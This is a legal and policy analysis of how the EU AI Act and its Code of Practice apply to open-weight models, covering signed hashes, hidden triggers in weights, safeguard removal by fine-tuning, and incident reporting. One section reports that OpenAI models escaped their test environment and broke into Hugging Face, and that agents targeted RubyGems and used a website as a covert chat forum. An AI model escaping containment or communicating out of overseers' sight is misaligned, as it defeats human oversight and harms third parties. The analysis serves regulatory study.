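A checksum, or hash, is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing even one weight produces a different string, so a user can compute the hash of a download and compare it with the one the developer published. This takes little compute. Hashing Kimi K3's 5.6 terabytes would take about an hour and a half at one gigabyte per second.

A hash is only as trustworthy as the page it comes from, because an attacker who takes over the developer's account can replace both the weights and the hash. A digital signature helps because the developer creates it with a secret key that the attacker doesn't have, and anyone can check it with a matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing AI models in April 2025. Signing doesn't help if the attacker also steals the secret key or if users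 don't check the signature.

A valid signature shows where a file came from, but not whether someone sabotaged the model during training. It also covers only the exact file. Many people run compressed versions of large models, often made by someone else, and compression changes the hash even when nobody has tampered with the model. Whoever compresses the model would have to sign the new file, and users would have to trust that person too.

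Customers of a hosting company can't check the model this way because they never see the file, so they can only test how the model behaves. In 2025, Moonshot published a test that compares how accurately different hosts' versions of Kimi K2 use software tools, with Moonshot's own service as the standard. It showed large differences between hosts. Such a test can catch a badly configured copy but would probably miss a hidden trigger.

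#### Scanning by hosts

Platforms such as Hugging Face scan uploaded files for malware and suspicious code. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face with malicious code that the platform's scanner had not flagged. The uploader had compressed the files in an unusual format, so the scanner could not read them properly, but the malicious code could still run. Hugging Face removed the models within a day of the report.

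The safetensors file format, which many open models now use, prevents most of these attacks by storing the weights without any code that could run when the file is opened. But neither the format nor the scanner protects against altered weights, because a model with a hidden trigger is still a file of numbers. Finding the trigger requires studying the model's behaviour or internal workings, and failing to find one doesn't prove that there is none.

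#### Does EU law require any of this?

The Code comes closest in its transparency chapter. The documentation form calls for evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a secure hash, "where available". Oliver and Bommasani mark this item for the AI Office and national authorities, who receive it only on request, and not for companies that build products on the model or for ordinary downloaders. The chapter encourages signatories to consider publishing what they document, but doesn't require them to publish a hash or sign the weights. Its measure on "integrity" covers the documents, not the weights.

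Signatories must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after a model reaches the market, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*. If the records include a hash of the weights, investigators could later check whether a copy involved in an incident matched the original.

Commitment 6 no longer applies at this stage, so only Article 55(1)(d) remains. Its phrase "cybersecurity protection for the model" could naturally include protection against tampering, at least on the provider's own repository page. Making the provider responsible for copies on other people's machines would require a much broader reading.

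The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products sold in the EU, may eventually matter more. It requires manufacturers to protect programs and data against unauthorised changes, and its main duties are due to apply from December 2027. The law covers software, but it's debatable whether a file of weights counts as software on its own.

Without waiting for an answer, a cautious provider can secure the account it uploads from, use a file format that carries no code, and publish signed hashes somewhere other than the download page. These steps cost very little compared with training a model, so a provider that skipped them would struggle to argue that its protection was adequate.

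## Who carries the duties once others modify the weights, and for how long?

Someone who downloads an open model, trains away its refusals and uploads the result usually has none of the duties in Article 55. The company that first put the model on the EU market remains its provider, and a modifier becomes a provider only after a very large amount of further training. However, neither the AI Act nor the Commission's guidelines specify how far the original provider's duties extend to altered copies, and only some of those duties have a clear end date.

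### The one-third rule

The Act recognises that people can fine-tune a model into a new one, but it doesn't specify when this makes them providers. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies another provider's model (a "downstream modifier") becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification as meeting this test, as an indication, if it used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

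The Commission doesn't seem to have revised this rule. The official page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered the original text in May 2026. A note by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, but the year is almost certainly a mistake for 2025.

Consider a model with 104 billion active weights, like Kimi K3, whose training took 3 × 10^25 operations:

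| | Operations | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 3 × 10^25 | 100% |
| Modifier becomes a provider | 10^25 | 33% |
| Same, if the modifier can't learn or estimate the original figure | 3.3 × 10^24 | 11% |
| The most that $1 million buys, at an assumed $2 per H100 chip-hour | 1.8 × 10^24 | 6% |
| Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens | 1.9 × 10^20 | 0.0006% |

The last row uses the amount of text in the longest attacks by O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to restore biology knowledge they had filtered out of their models. Such a run would have to be more than 50,000 times larger to make the modifier a provider. Removing ordinary safeguards takes even less compute. An attacker who spent a million dollars, the minimum budget OpenAI assumed when it tested gpt-oss, would also stay below the threshold.

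A modifier could use 9 × 10^24 operations to modify this model, probably more than OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b, without becoming a provider. The Commission expects few modifications to cross the threshold for now and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. It chose a relative threshold because training on the same amount of data takes more computing power for a larger model.

Under the third row of the table, if the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing power the original model took to train, the guidelines use the Act's threshold of 10^25 instead, so the limit drops to a third of that. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore make it easier for those who modify its model to count as providers.

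The guidelines also don't specify whether successive modifications add up, as the law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Orrick advises modifiers to keep a running total. If modifications do add up, two rounds of 6 × 10^24 operations by one company would together cross the threshold. If two companies did one round each, probably neither would become a provider, even though the final model might be just as different from the original.

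Someone whose changes to a systemic-risk model cross the threshold becomes the provider of the modified model, and must notify the European Commission and comply with Article 55 as well as Article 53. The guidelines limit the documentation and copyright duties in Article 53 to the changes and the new training data, but they set no similar limit on notification or the Article 55 duties. Such a limit would be hard to apply anyway, because nobody can sensibly assess how a change affects the risk of a biological attack without testing the whole modified model. The Commission's general FAQ gives the incomplete impression that documenting the changes and the new training data is enough.

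### Does removing the safeguards make someone a provider?

Computing power is only an indicator, though. The underlying test includes whether a modification significantly changes the model's systemic risk, and removing a model's refusals could do that with very little computing power. The AI Office could therefore argue that whoever uploads a version without refusals is its provider.

The Commission probably won't argue this often. Its FAQ says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and equates these with crossing the one-third threshold. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson said businesses that make small modifications should not have to carry all the obligations.

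Another, more principled objection is that the Code already counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the original model for risk assessment. If the provider assumed that someone would remove the model's refusals and still found the risk acceptable, its assessment already covered a copy without them.

This objection is weaker when the provider relied on a safeguard it expected to last. Suppose a provider filters biology out of its training data and justifies publishing the weights by arguing that the knowledge would be hard to put back. Someone then finds a way to restore it with only 10^22 operations and uploads the result. The modifier has used a tiny share of the original computing power but has changed the risk in a way the provider considered unlikely. This would be the strongest case for applying the underlying test without the compute threshold.

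Under the EU AI Act, only someone who supplies a model commercially in the EU counts as a provider. A criminal who keeps an altered copy for private use doesn't supply it to anyone, and a hobbyist who shares one for free may not be acting commercially. The Act's rules for general-purpose models therefore reach few of the people who remove safeguards. Criminal law can still apply to what they do with the model, and the Act's separate rules on AI systems can apply if they build a product.

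### What the original provider answers for

If a modification falls below the threshold, the guidelines don't name anyone as responsible for the modified version. The law firm Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, even if it had nothing to do with the change. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, similarly concludes that a company that does modest fine-tuning takes on no model duties beyond those the original provider already has.

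Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider of the model only if the change is significant. Orrick and CMS seem to differ on whether branding matters too. Orrick sees an exception if the modifier markets the model under its own name, based on the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules. CMS describes a company that sells an AI system under its own brand and, if the fine-tuning was modest, considers it the provider of the system but not of the model. On Hugging Face, altered models appear under the uploader's account and often have a new name, so a broad version of Orrick's exception could turn many small developers into providers. That is hard to reconcile with the guidelines' requirement of a significant change.

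The guidelines' account of the model lifecycle doesn't settle who carries the duties once others modify the weights. Further development by the provider, or on its behalf, belongs to the same model's lifecycle. For changes by anyone else, the guidelines refer to the section on downstream modifiers, which covers only when a modifier becomes a provider. In that section, the Commission justifies giving heavy modifiers their own Article 55 duties by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large changes will affect systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller changes and should include them in its assessment.

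The European Commission's Code supports this reading, because its rules on mitigations and safety margins take into account what others may do to the model. One of its recitals says the assessment should also cover, as far as reasonably foreseeable, the software others may integrate the model into and the computing power available to run it.

The most defensible view is that the provider has to foresee the kinds of derivatives people will make, but isn't responsible for each one as if it were the provider's own product. If a copy with the safeguards removed appears a week after release, that alone doesn't put the provider in breach, but the provider is in a much worse position if its Model Report assumed that nobody would make such a copy. The provider doesn't have to write a new Model Report for every fine-tuned version, but what it learns from these versions may require it to update its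 existing report, and it may have to report serious incidents involving them.

Below the threshold, someone who modifies open weights has full control of the altered copy but no duties as a model provider. Yet the guidelines suggest that when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, control over the weights may help determine who made the modification. An AI Office document summarised in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* also links responsibility to the level of modification and to operational control.

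#### Could a licence close the gap?

The Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider what they have changed. Orrick therefore suggests that providers add such a duty to their contracts, along with audit rights, limits on fine-tuning and compensation for any fines that a modifier causes. It warns that open-source providers could lose their exemptions under the Act by adding these terms, because the exemptions require a licence that lets people use, modify and share the model freely.

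That warning doesn't apply to providers of systemic-risk models, who don't get the exemptions anyway. Such a provider could demand reports from everyone who fine-tunes its model and lose nothing under the Act, though it might lose users to a competitor with a simpler licence.

Enforcement is the bigger obstacle. A reporting clause might work for a few dozen hosting companies and large business users, but the people most likely to remove safeguards for harmful purposes are also the least likely to report it.

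### Licences that exclude the EU

A developer outside the EU might avoid the duties by forbidding use of its model in the EU. The Commission's guidelines cover the case where such a developer supplies a model to another company outside the EU, which builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU. The Commission normally treats the model as being on the EU market too, and the original developer as its provider. But if the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use in products meant for the EU, the company selling the product becomes the model's provider instead.

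If a licence excludes the EU but anyone in Paris can download the weights, the AI Office could argue that the developer is still supplying the EU market. Blocking downloads from the EU would make the exclusion more credible, even though copies would soon appear elsewhere. Adding the exclusion after a worldwide release probably wouldn't work, because "placing on the market" refers to the first time a model becomes available, which would already have happened.

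A valid exclusion moves the duties to a company that is badly placed to carry them out. A European start-up that built its product on the model would have to meet Article 55 for a model it didn't train, probably without access to the training data or the developer's own tests. It would also violate the licence. Most start-ups would sensibly choose another model.

If nobody sells the model or a product based on it in the EU, it may have no provider under the Act. Someone abroad could still use it to attack a European hospital. An exclusion clause therefore limits the developer's legal exposure much more than it protects people in the EU.

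### When each duty ends

The Code's duties end at different times, and some have no stated end:

| Duty | When it ends |
|---|---|
| Security mitigations (Commitment 6) | When the weights become public |
| Post-market monitoring (Measure 3.5) | When the model is retired from being made available on the market |
| Six-monthly Model Report updates (Measure 7.6) | When the model is no longer among the company's most capable; exceptions may apply earlier |
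| Model Report updates when the justification weakens (Measure 7.6) | No date given |
| Tracking and reporting serious incidents (Commitment 9) | No date given; covers the "entire model lifecycle" |
| Keeping incident records (Measure 9.4) | At least five years after the incident or the record, whichever is later |
| Keeping technical documentation (Measure 10.1) | At least ten years after the model reaches the market |

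If Amazon's Ergo is a systemic-risk model, for example, Amazon must keep the model's documentation until at least December 2036. Few people may be using Ergo by then, but the records could still help investigators or researchers.

#### Does deleting the repository end monitoring?

The glossary doesn't specify who has to stop making the model available. If only the provider has to stop, it can end its monitoring duty by deleting its repository page and closing its API, even if ten other companies still sell access to the model. This reading has some appeal, since "retirement" sounds like a decision by the provider.

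The other reading, which fits the text better, is that monitoring continues as long as anyone supplies the model commercially in the EU. The Code adopts the Act's definitions, and the Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. That definition isn't limited to supply by the original provider. This reading also suits the Code's purpose, because otherwise a company could stop monitoring a widely used model by deleting the model's web page. Deleting the page would also remove one of the few places where the provider can warn users or offer them a safer version.

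On either reading, the Code's monitoring duty can end while people are still running private copies or sharing the file for free. The Act may go further, since the guidelines extend assessment and mitigation to the whole period of a model's use. Taken literally, this would mean the duty continues until nobody is running a copy, which nobody could verify. Measures must be proportionate to the risks, however, which presumably lets a provider do less as a model falls out of use.

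#### When do report updates stop?

The six-monthly updates apply only to a company's most capable models on the market. Similarly safe models are exempt. A company can also skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report, or if it will launch a more capable model within a month.

Developers release new models so often that many open models may never reach a second report under this rule. Moonshot, for example, released K3.1 Pro about three months after K3. But the two probably count as versions of one model, so if Moonshot had signed, it would still have to keep a report on that model up to date.

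The company must also update the Model Report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been materially undermined. This duty has no fixed interval and doesn't lapse when the company launches a better model.

#### Can a model age out of the upper tier?

A model that was among the most advanced in 2026 may be unremarkable by 2029. The guidelines acknowledge that the standard for "most advanced" will change, but they don't explain how an ageing model leaves the upper tier. A provider can contest the compute presumption when it notifies the Commission. If the Commission has designated a model as having equivalent capabilities or impact, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, citing new reasons. The guidelines describe no similar review for a model that entered that tier through the compute threshold and has since been overtaken.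 Its provider could ask the AI Office informally, or wait for the Commission to raise the threshold.

### A frozen model that gains new tools

Suppose a company publishes a model that completes a simulated network attack in one of 50 attempts. A year later, volunteers release free software that gives the model better tools and manages its time. With the same weights, the model now succeeds in half of its attempts.

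Under Measure 7.6, access to new tools can change a model's capabilities or affordances, so the company can't argue that its model hasn't changed. For the same reason, it can't rely on the "no change" exception to the six-monthly updates. Once it becomes aware of the software, it has to repeat the outdated parts of its risk assessment and update the report within a reasonable time.

The duty to update the report depends on the company finding out about the new software, which may never happen if it has stopped monitoring because it retired the model. The end of monitoring therefore matters more than the table suggests, because it can leave the open-ended duties with nothing to trigger them.

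An update can't fix existing copies, but the AI Office can learn from it that a model in circulation has become more dangerous. The company also gets better evidence for the safety margin on its next release, since it now knows how much outside tools can add.

New tools can bring a model into the upper tier after publication. According to the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates systemic-risk models. A company might publish a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations and owe no Article 55 duties until the Commission designates the model a year later and informs the company. By then, the company would have lost its best opportunity to reduce the risk, without having broken any rule. The AI Office could reasonably ask for new tests and better monitoring, but not for a staged release, because the weights would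 already be public.

### A provider that dissolves or walks away

A company that loses interest in its model is still the provider. It keeps its duties even if it dismisses its safety team or ignores the Commission's letters, and the Commission can fine it. If the company is dissolved, it no longer exists to be fined, and neither the guidelines nor the Code appears to have a rule for this case.

If the provider merges into another company, that company would normally inherit these duties along with the provider's debts and contracts. Someone who only buys the provider's servers, hires its staff or hosts the weights probably wouldn't.

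Research collaborations are especially exposed to this problem. Under the guidelines, the provider of a model developed by a consortium is usually the consortium's coordinator but can be the consortium itself. A university that coordinates the work will probably still exist when the grant runs out, but if the consortium is the provider, there may be nobody left to update the report two years later. Partners who plan to publish a large model would do well to agree beforehand on who will keep the records and answer the AI Office.

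Article 54 of the Act requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU, who must keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market. That could preserve some information about the model after its developer has gone, but the representative can't carry on the developer's safety work. Providers based in the EU don't need a representative, so their documentation lacks this protection.

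For high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, Article 18 requires each member state to decide how authorities will keep access to the documentation if a provider goes bankrupt or ceases its activity. The chapter on general-purpose models has no equivalent rule. If a European open-weight developer that had signed the Code went out of business, the Model Report already in the AI Office's files might be the most detailed remaining account of the model's risks.

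## How can a provider detect and report incidents in copies it cannot see?

A provider can keep its risk assessment up to date only if it learns how people use its model. Once the weights are public, it has no logs of most of that use, but Article 55(1)(c) still requires it to track and report serious incidents. It will depend on victims, security researchers, hosting companies and the police to learn about incidents, and its reports will contain much less information than those of a company that runs its model itself.

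### What counts as a serious incident?

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, a serious incident is a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system that causes at least one of these harms, whether directly or indirectly:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

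The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised the confusion this causes.

Article 55 puts the reporting duty on providers of models, although the definition of a serious incident refers to AI systems. A model becomes a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. If someone builds a hacking agent around an open model, the agent is the AI system, but the model's provider has to report if the model contributed to one of the listed harms. Recital 115 says providers should report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident", and the definition includes indirect causes. The Code's deadlines, in the European Commission's text, also apply when the involvement of a signatory's model led directly or indirectly to the harm. A provider could argue that incidents are a matter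 for whoever built the system, but this argument is weak because it would leave Article 55(1)(c) with almost nothing to cover.

The Commission has interpreted the definition of a serious incident in detail, but in draft guidance on a different duty, incident reporting for high-risk AI systems. It opened a consultation on the draft on 26 September 2025, as announced in the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The draft, the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), expressly excludes general-purpose models. Providers of those models will probably consult it anyway, because both duties use the same definition.

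Under the draft, an incident causes a harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. Indirect effects count, such as a wrong analysis of a scan that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. The draft limits this to intended uses and reasonably foreseeable misuse. A cyberattack is clearly foreseeable misuse of a systemic-risk model, because the Code requires every signatory to assess that risk. Causation is harder to establish for open weights, because an attacker who used Kimi K3 could often have used a DeepSeek model instead. The provider might therefore argue that the attack would have happened anyway. The phrase "in its concrete form" weakens this argument, because it ties the test to the attack that took place, not one the attacker might have carried out with another model.

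### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI disclosed this publicly and notified the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

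A break-in is not itself one of the harms listed in the definition, so whether it counts as a serious incident is open to doubt. It is debatable whether Hugging Face's servers are critical infrastructure, and any disruption would also have to be irreversible. An intruder who reads personal data could breach data-protection law, which protects a fundamental right, but the Commission's draft would count only significant, large-scale interference with such rights. Under the draft, harm to property depends mainly on whether the owner can still use it, a test that suits a wrecked machine better than a server that somebody entered and left. If a model broke into a company, copied some files and did nothing else, its provider could plausibly argue that no serious incident had occurred.

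The Code is stricter here because Measure 9.3 sets a separate deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and cases where a model copies out its own weights. The AI Office therefore has a clear basis for expecting a report from OpenAI, which has signed the Code. A company that hasn't signed, such as Moonshot, could argue that a voluntary code can't add to the Act's list of harms.

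It is also disputed whether the duties cover models still in testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's position that they apply across a model's whole lifecycle. It also quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, who sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing, because the Act is built around placing products on the market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that even models a company never releases may fall under the Act. The Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, which Euronews presents as the first enforcement test of the rules (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026), may help to settle this. An open-weight provider can't claim that a model it has already published is exempt because it is still in testing,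 but it might claim this for versions it keeps back, such as one trained for hacking tests.

OpenAI did not report every incident. In September 2026, independent researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information. It said it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI also did not report a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised chat forum. Euractiv suggests that the company may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly.

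These cases are a bad sign for detecting and reporting incidents with open-weight models. OpenAI's own agents were involved, so it was far better placed to investigate than a provider whose model runs on a stranger's computer, but the public still heard about RubyGems from outsiders. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, finds that recent incidents similarly came to light through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, their victims and government evaluators. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies currently decide how, when and what to report.

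### Monitoring without logs

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor their models after release and gives eleven examples of how to do it. Signatories must take the examples into account but don't have to use them all. Measure 9.1 calls for them to consider the same methods for tracking serious incidents. It also requires them to review outside sources, such as police reports and incident databases, and to make it easier for other people to report incidents.

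| Method | Needs access to the model's use? | What it can reveal about downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|
| Logging and analysing inputs and outputs | Yes | Nothing, unless the operator shares its logs |
| Reading a model's hidden reasoning | Yes | Nothing; the Code gives this example only for models whose weights aren't public |
| Monitoring the provider's own products (required if it has any) | Yes | Only patterns of misuse that also turn up there |
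| User feedback, talks with affected groups, reporting channels and incident forms | No | Whatever users, victims and hosts choose to report |
| Bug bounties, public evaluations and support for outside research | No | What the model can do and how its safeguards fail |
| Watching software repositories, known malware, forums and social media | No | Altered copies, tools built on the model, and misuse that people discuss |
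| Collecting information on breaches of the licence | No | Misuse that someone has already noticed |
| Reviewing police and media reports, research papers and incident databases | No | Known incidents, often late and without the name of a model |

Nine of the eleven examples work without access to anyone's logs, and so do both extra requirements in Measure 9.1. An open-weight provider therefore can't claim that monitoring is impossible. But its sample is biased, because methods that don't use logs mostly find misuse that somebody has published, boasted about or failed to hide, while logs record every request to a service, including those from people trying to stay unnoticed.

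In September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service and traced it to a group that it believed was working for the Chinese state. The group was using Claude in attacks on about thirty organisations. Anthropic closed the accounts and notified victims. If the group had run an open model on its own servers, the model's developer would have had no accounts or logs to examine.

For a model the size of Kimi K3, hosting companies hold many of the logs that the provider lacks. The Code's recitals encourage agreements to share safety information with licensees and with companies that build on a model. A provider could ask the ten largest hosts to report suspected serious incidents to it, without asking for customers' conversations. The hosts might be reluctant, since a report could embarrass them and upset customers. Such an agreement wouldn't cover anyone who runs the model privately.

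Open weights have one advantage for monitoring. The Code accepts public download as one way to give independent evaluators the access it requires after release. Researchers can then study the published version without asking permission, and the provider cannot withdraw access if it dislikes their findings. An open-weight provider may therefore hear about weaknesses in its model from more people than a closed provider would, though a weakness is not in itself an incident.

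Reporting channels are the cheapest improvement. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on others' models. A provider could link to these from the model's download page, next to its own incident form. Most downloaders would ignore the links, but a security researcher who found something worrying would know where to report it.

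### What investigators have found so far

The documented misuse of open-weight models in 2025 and early 2026 gives some idea of what a provider could learn this way.

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported malware that attackers had emailed to government officials. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to the Russian hacking group APT28. The malware used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, to generate commands, which it then ran. It sent its requests to the model through Hugging Face's API, so a host could have had records of them, though Alibaba probably did not.

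A month later, the security company ESET described ransomware that used gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of two open-weight models OpenAI had released three weeks earlier. The ransomware turned out to be a research prototype from New York University with no known victims. A provider that watched malware databases would have spotted it quickly, but would also have had to work out that it had not been used in an attack.

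The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, confirmed 1,286 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2025, up from two in the same period of 2024. It said offenders appeared to have fine-tuned freely available models. The videos were enough for the charity to establish the harm, but not to identify who had altered which model.

Researchers can sometimes observe private copies directly. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 computers that were running open models through the program Ollama and that anyone could reach over the internet. The researchers could read the operators' standing instructions to the model on roughly a quarter of these machines, and judged that 7.5% of those instructions could enable harmful activity. Such a survey would miss properly secured machines.

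None of these cases clearly involved a systemic-risk model. By the usual rule of thumb, Qwen2.5-Coder took about half of the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations to train, and gpt-oss-20b took less than the larger gpt-oss model, which was also below the threshold. This is only mildly reassuring about the strongest models. In the two malware cases, investigators could identify the model because its name was in the code. Attackers who leave the name out are less likely to appear in the record.

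### Tracing an attack to a particular model

A provider has to report an incident only if it has some reason to think its model was involved. The best evidence is usually something the attacker leaves behind, such as a model's name in malware, saved prompts or the weights themselves. If the police recover the weights, the provider can compare them with its own. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so an altered copy tends to remain recognisably close to the original. The comparison won't work for a new model trained on the original's outputs, because the two sets of weights may have nothing in common.

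Investigators who can send prompts to a suspicious service but can't see its files can try fingerprinting, which means identifying a model from the way it answers. LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that Pasquini and colleagues presented in 2024, distinguished 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy after as few as eight prompts. This could help identify the model behind a scam chatbot that is still online. A private copy with unusual fine-tuning would be harder to recognise, and the attacker may have shut it down before anyone looks. Asking a model for its name is unreliable, since models trained on another model's outputs sometimes give that model's name.

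When only the output is available, a watermark could in principle identify its source. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice that readers don't notice but software can detect. Developers usually add it in a separate step, which operators of an open model can skip. Gu and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model can instead be trained to produce the pattern itself, but they found that further training on ordinary text removed it. Even a watermark that survived further training would do little to identify the source of most cyberattacks, because short commands allow too little variation in wording to hold a detectable pattern.

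GovAI recommends that lawmakers require more reliable ways to attribute the actions of AI agents. This seems feasible for agents that run on a company's own service. For downloaded models, attribution will probably continue to depend mainly on forensic evidence for some time, and the provider will usually learn of that evidence from the police or from the security firm that the victim hires.

### Deadlines that start with awareness

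The Act requires reports "without undue delay", and Measure 9.3 of the Code turns this into deadlines for an initial report:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

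The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. These duties apply if the company suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model caused the harm, even if it has no proof.

The deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, not from the incident. An earlier start would be unfair, since a company can't report what it doesn't know, but the rule gives an open-weight provider a reason not to look. Suppose two companies have each published a similar model, and each model contributes to ten serious incidents in a year. One company monitors malware databases and talks to hosts, so it learns of four incidents, files four reports and spends months answering questions about them. The other hears of only one incident, from a newspaper, so its model looks safer to anyone who counts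 reports.

The main protection against this is the separate duty to keep track of incidents. A provider that never looks for them can break Article 55(1)(c) without missing a reporting deadline. The Code requires providers to review outside sources, and a recital explains that they have to gather relevant information before incidents happen, because it may be lost or overwritten by the time they hear of one. For open weights, this could mean saving altered copies and the pages that describe them when they appear, since uploaders may delete them later. It could also mean keeping a list of the hosts that offer the model.

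The duty's effectiveness depends on how closely the AI Office checks compliance. Soares reports that the office's first requests for information, in August 2026, already covered post-market monitoring. A provider with no record of a widely reported incident will struggle to claim that it kept track. The AI Office would find it much harder to fault a provider for missing an incident that nobody else had connected to the model.

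Companies may also hold back reports because they fear the consequences. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* stresses that, according to the Commission, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But reporting doesn't give a company immunity, and a good report may describe exactly how a safeguard failed, which the AI Office can then ask more about. GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection in return for early and candid reports. These would be especially useful for open-weight models, because their providers could often stay silent with little risk of anyone finding out.

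Near misses have no reporting deadline of their own. A company may have to reassess its framework or update its Model Report after one, and an incident report should include any near misses that seem connected to the incident. GovAI wants near-miss reporting to be mandatory. An open-weight provider could report near misses from its own tests and service, but it would usually have nothing to report when an attack using a private copy failed.

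#### The Commission's template

On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents involving systemic-risk models. Its fields match the information the Code requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The Commission said the form would promote consistent and transparent reporting, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). A company that hasn't signed the Code can also use the form, and would be wise to do so because it shows what the AI Office expects to receive.

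The form is more useful to a company that has decided to report than to one that is unsure whether an event is serious enough, which was the difficulty with RubyGems. There is also little foreign practice to borrow from. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

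### A hospital attack, item by item

In an invented case, someone downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on hacking tasks and runs it on a private server. On 3 March, they use the altered copy to help them break into a hospital's network and encrypt its files. The hospital cancels operations for three weeks and permanently loses some patient records. On 10 September, the police seize the server and find the weights. On 14 September, they tell the model's provider.

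Measure 9.2 lists nine items that the provider must track and report to the best of its knowledge:

| Item | What the provider could know | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | Approximate dates | The hospital, the press or the police |
| 2. Harm and victims | The general picture, but few details about patients | The hospital or health authorities |
| 3. Chain of events | Part of it | The police or the hospital's security firm |
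| 4. Model involved | Yes, if it can examine the seized weights | The police, then its own comparison |
| 5. Material showing the model's involvement | Only what investigators share | The police |
| 6. Its own response | Everything | Itself |
| 7. Advice to the authorities | Everything | Itself |
| 8. Root cause, including the inputs and outputs | Probably blank, unless the server kept a record | The police |
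| 9. Related patterns from monitoring | Perhaps similar altered copies on public sites | Its own monitoring, hosts or researchers |

If the attacker had used the provider's API to attack the hospital, the provider could probably have filled in most of item 8 from its own logs within days. In this case, the provider can at best study the altered copy, if the police hand it over, and test whether the fine-tuning defeated the original safeguards. That would explain how the copy became dangerous, but not what it did inside the hospital's network.

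The blanks don't put the provider in breach. The initial report needs only items 1 to 7, and under Measure 9.2 companies should record which information they don't yet have. Even if the provider can only name the model and state that the rest is unknown, the report would still be useful, especially if other hospitals had suffered similar attacks.

The deadline depends on the harm. The Commission's draft for high-risk systems treats the permanent loss of patient data as an irreversible disruption. If the hospital counts as critical infrastructure, the provider has two days, so its initial report is due on 16 September, more than six months after the attack. If the hospital had restored every record from backups, the five-day limit for a cybersecurity breach would probably apply. The draft recommends sending an initial report even when it isn't yet clear whether a disruption is irreversible.

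The final report is due within 60 days of the incident being resolved, a deadline that is hard to apply here because the Code's reporting measures don't explain what "resolved" means. If the incident was resolved when the hospital reopened in late March, the deadline passed in May, before the provider had heard of the incident. The sensible reading is that the period can't end before the provider learns that its model was involved. Alternatively, the incident might remain unresolved as long as the altered copy is in circulation. The provider would then have to update the AI Office every four weeks, possibly for years, about a copy it can't remove.

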